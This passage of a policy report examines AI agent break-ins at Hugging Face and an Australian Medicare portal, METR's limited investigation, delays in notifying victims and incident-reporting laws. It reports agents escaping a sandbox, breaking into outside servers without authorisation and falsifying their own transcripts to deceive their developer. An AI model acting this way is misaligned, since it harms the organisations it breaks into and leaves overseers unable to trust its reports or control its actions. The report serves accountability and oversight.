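- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how much the agents had compromised;
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work.

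METR also could not investigate whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start of the agreed period because an agent first gained administrator access to the package store that day, but checking this was also out of scope. Fortune (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts METR received came from that week.

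The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They originally planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information from METR's text that was not already public. For example, it removed the size of the agents' budgets and details of how it had trained the internal research model. OpenAI allowed only thirty excerpts of raw chain of thought, so METR had to paraphrase most of the reasoning it wanted to quote. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

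In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without noting it in the text. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. Such a statement is useful because readers cannot judge a passage they never see, but it works only if they trust METR to object when it should.

### Credit without independence

Some readers did not consider METR's work independent. They argued that OpenAI had controlled the questions, the data and the final text, and then took credit for letting outsiders in. METR took no fee, but it had a reason to be gentle with OpenAI because it used the company's free computing credits and would need another invitation to investigate the next incident.

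METR concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that it was "consciously aware" that its work might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this awareness affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions and thinks OpenAI's cooperation sets a strong precedent.

The worry about discouraging developers is reasonable as long as they can refuse, but it could apply to almost any unwelcome finding. METR doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't tell whether they concerned a few adjectives or something more substantial.

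The report is better than the critics' account would suggest. METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive and documented the agents' tampering with transcripts, and OpenAI supplied much more data when METR's drafts pointed out gaps. METR could say a lot about the agents, but the terms were still damaging because they left it unable to say why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, or whether OpenAI had rewarded similar behaviour in training. OpenAI had the most to lose on these two questions, and the public still depends on OpenAI to answer them.

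### What METR had asked for

The day before it signed, METR published a description of what it considered a proper investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts. The August report was at best one of these narrower investigations.

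Anthropic offered more in September, when it signed an agreement with METR about its own four incidents:

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300 that OpenAI selected | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
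| Running the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Under discussion in July |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Searches of the training data, ideally also retraining without parts of it | Out of scope | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |

Anthropic went further on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

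METR may also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That gives Anthropic a reason not to interpret the categories of removable material too broadly. Most outside evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

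Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. A bank can't ask those inspectors to leave, which is their most important feature, but Anthropic could end its arrangement. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, which it could also withdraw.

A separate METR report, published on 5 November, shows that redaction can limit outside scrutiny even when investigators choose their own conclusions. The report was about the pace of Anthropic's research, not the break-ins, and work on it began before the October arrangement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had complete independence but conceded that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder for outsiders to check. He said the redacted details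 were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but nobody outside the two organisations can assess it.

### The comparison with air accidents

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the OpenAI investigation to one after a plane crash, saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope in this way. Fortune concluded that AI needs a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

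The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works roughly like this for aviation. It decides what to investigate and can subpoena records and witnesses. It uses the manufacturer's engineers because they know the aircraft best, but they work under the board's direction and may not release findings without its consent. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided what the investigators could release.

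An equivalent board for AI would remove METR's dilemma, because it could investigate without an invitation. It could also reduce a developer's fear of collecting evidence against itself. US law bars the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, and the board's job is to prevent further accidents rather than to punish anyone.

Parts of the air-crash model would be hard to apply to AI. Plane crashes are rare and obvious, whereas developers were looking into tens of thousands of AI episodes by September 2026, most of which harmed nobody. A board would need a threshold for opening a case, and it would miss anything the developer hadn't noticed or reported. It would also need people who can read millions of tokens of agent reasoning and the computing power to help them, and AI companies have nearly all of both. At first it might have to hire or borrow the same few specialists who now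 depend on invitations from developers, though they would then be backed by subpoena power.

### The Medicare portal

Around the time METR's investigators were first at OpenAI, the company searched its old runs and found a break-in at an Australian government agency. It did not tell the agency for about a month. Much of what followed is public because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled a timeline from them.

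OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

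The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, local time, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Agency staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

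Services Australia then treated OpenAI's email much like any other report of a software flaw. Its staff began validating the flaw on the Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The breach was public by 24 September, and Health Tech World was among the outlets that reported it, in *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

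So the Australian government was responsible for days of the delay and OpenAI for weeks. Sending the email to a public inbox also added to the delay, because a report of a website flaw that arrives there does not obviously warrant a phone call to the prime minister.

### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney and opened with an apology. Sam Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

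By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

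KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports two explanations from Kwon for how OpenAI handled the breach. The company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the victims, and its staff saw the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical staff rather than ministers. The second explanation accounts for the public inbox. The first is a weak excuse for a month's silence, because OpenAI could have warned Services Australia on the first day that a flaw existed and sent the details later. The flaw was presumably still there for others to find during that month.

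Kwon accepted this and said OpenAI would now notify victims even when it had only partial information. For example, he said, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack the week before the hearing, within 48 hours. He credited live monitoring of models in training, which raises an alarm when they interact with the internet in ways they should not.

The older cases will take much longer. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data from tests going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The public knows the names of only some, so most presumably preferred to keep quiet or had little to report.

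Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for similar breaches in Australia and found none. The Australian government has set up a task force and is considering whether the Medicare hack broke the law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

### How long the victims waited

| Case | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Developer told the victim | Public |
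|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one had still not responded by 30 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |

Most of the delay in the Medicare case and in Anthropic's earliest case came before the developer knew about the incident. Only better monitoring can shorten this delay, because a reporting deadline can't start until somebody notices the incident. Late detection is why Anthropic's fourth victim, whose system an agent entered in January, waited at least seven months to be told.

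Developers can control the time between discovery and notice much more easily. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and wrote to the victims the following Monday. Its investigation was still at an early stage, and some of its conclusions later turned out to be wrong. OpenAI took about four weeks to give notice in the Medicare case. It had more incidents to sort through, which may be a better excuse than the one Kwon gave, but it published a 38-page report about Hugging Face during those weeks.

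The short interval for Hugging Face is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI usually tells victims. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI discovered its own part only while talking to Hugging Face, so it could hardly have hidden this.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules could require a developer to report an incident of this kind:

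| | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of specified kinds, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
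| New York: RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Close to California's definition, after amendments in 2026 |
| European Union: AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the accompanying code of practice says 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 to 15 days for other incidents | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

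California's definition excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym tested hacking, so that exception probably would not cover agents that falsified their transcripts or broke out of OpenAI's sandbox. But nobody was injured, and California counts harm as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack only if its agents' deception had materially increased the risk of harm on that scale, which lawyers could argue either way.

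The law almost certainly does not cover the Medicare breach, because the agent attacked an outside server, hurt nobody and is not known to have deceived OpenAI. If the law had covered it, OpenAI would have had to file a report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

The European rules are less clear about tests. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that gets onto the live internet by accident fits neither description well. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, refers to incidents throughout a model's life. But the Act's duties apply to providers of models on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was already on sale, would be easier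 to bring under the rules.

All three laws send the report to a government office, and none sets a deadline for telling the victim. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. A developer could comply fully without telling the organisation its agent had broken into. An Australian law designed to cover the Medicare case would need a lower threshold and a separate duty to notify the victim.

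### Inquiries in Washington

Two US senators put questions to OpenAI in September. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, reports that Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company on 9 September and asked for answers by the 24th. A letter with that deadline, published by Capitol Releases, asks for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and did something unauthorised. It also asks whether OpenAI restricted what METR and Redwood could see. The letter cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

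Senator Josh Hawley went further and announced an investigation by a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. His letter contained 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The questions cover the parts of the story that METR had to leave out, including what OpenAI did after it discovered the problem. The subcommittee would have to issue a subpoena to compel answers.

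The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has that kind of power. It can open an investigation on its own initiative and demand documents and testimony, including records that OpenAI withheld from METR. But in such cases it mainly polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would more likely ask whether a company misled its customers than why an agent attacked a stranger's server. It normally keeps its evidence confidential unless it brings a case, and many of its investigations end without one.
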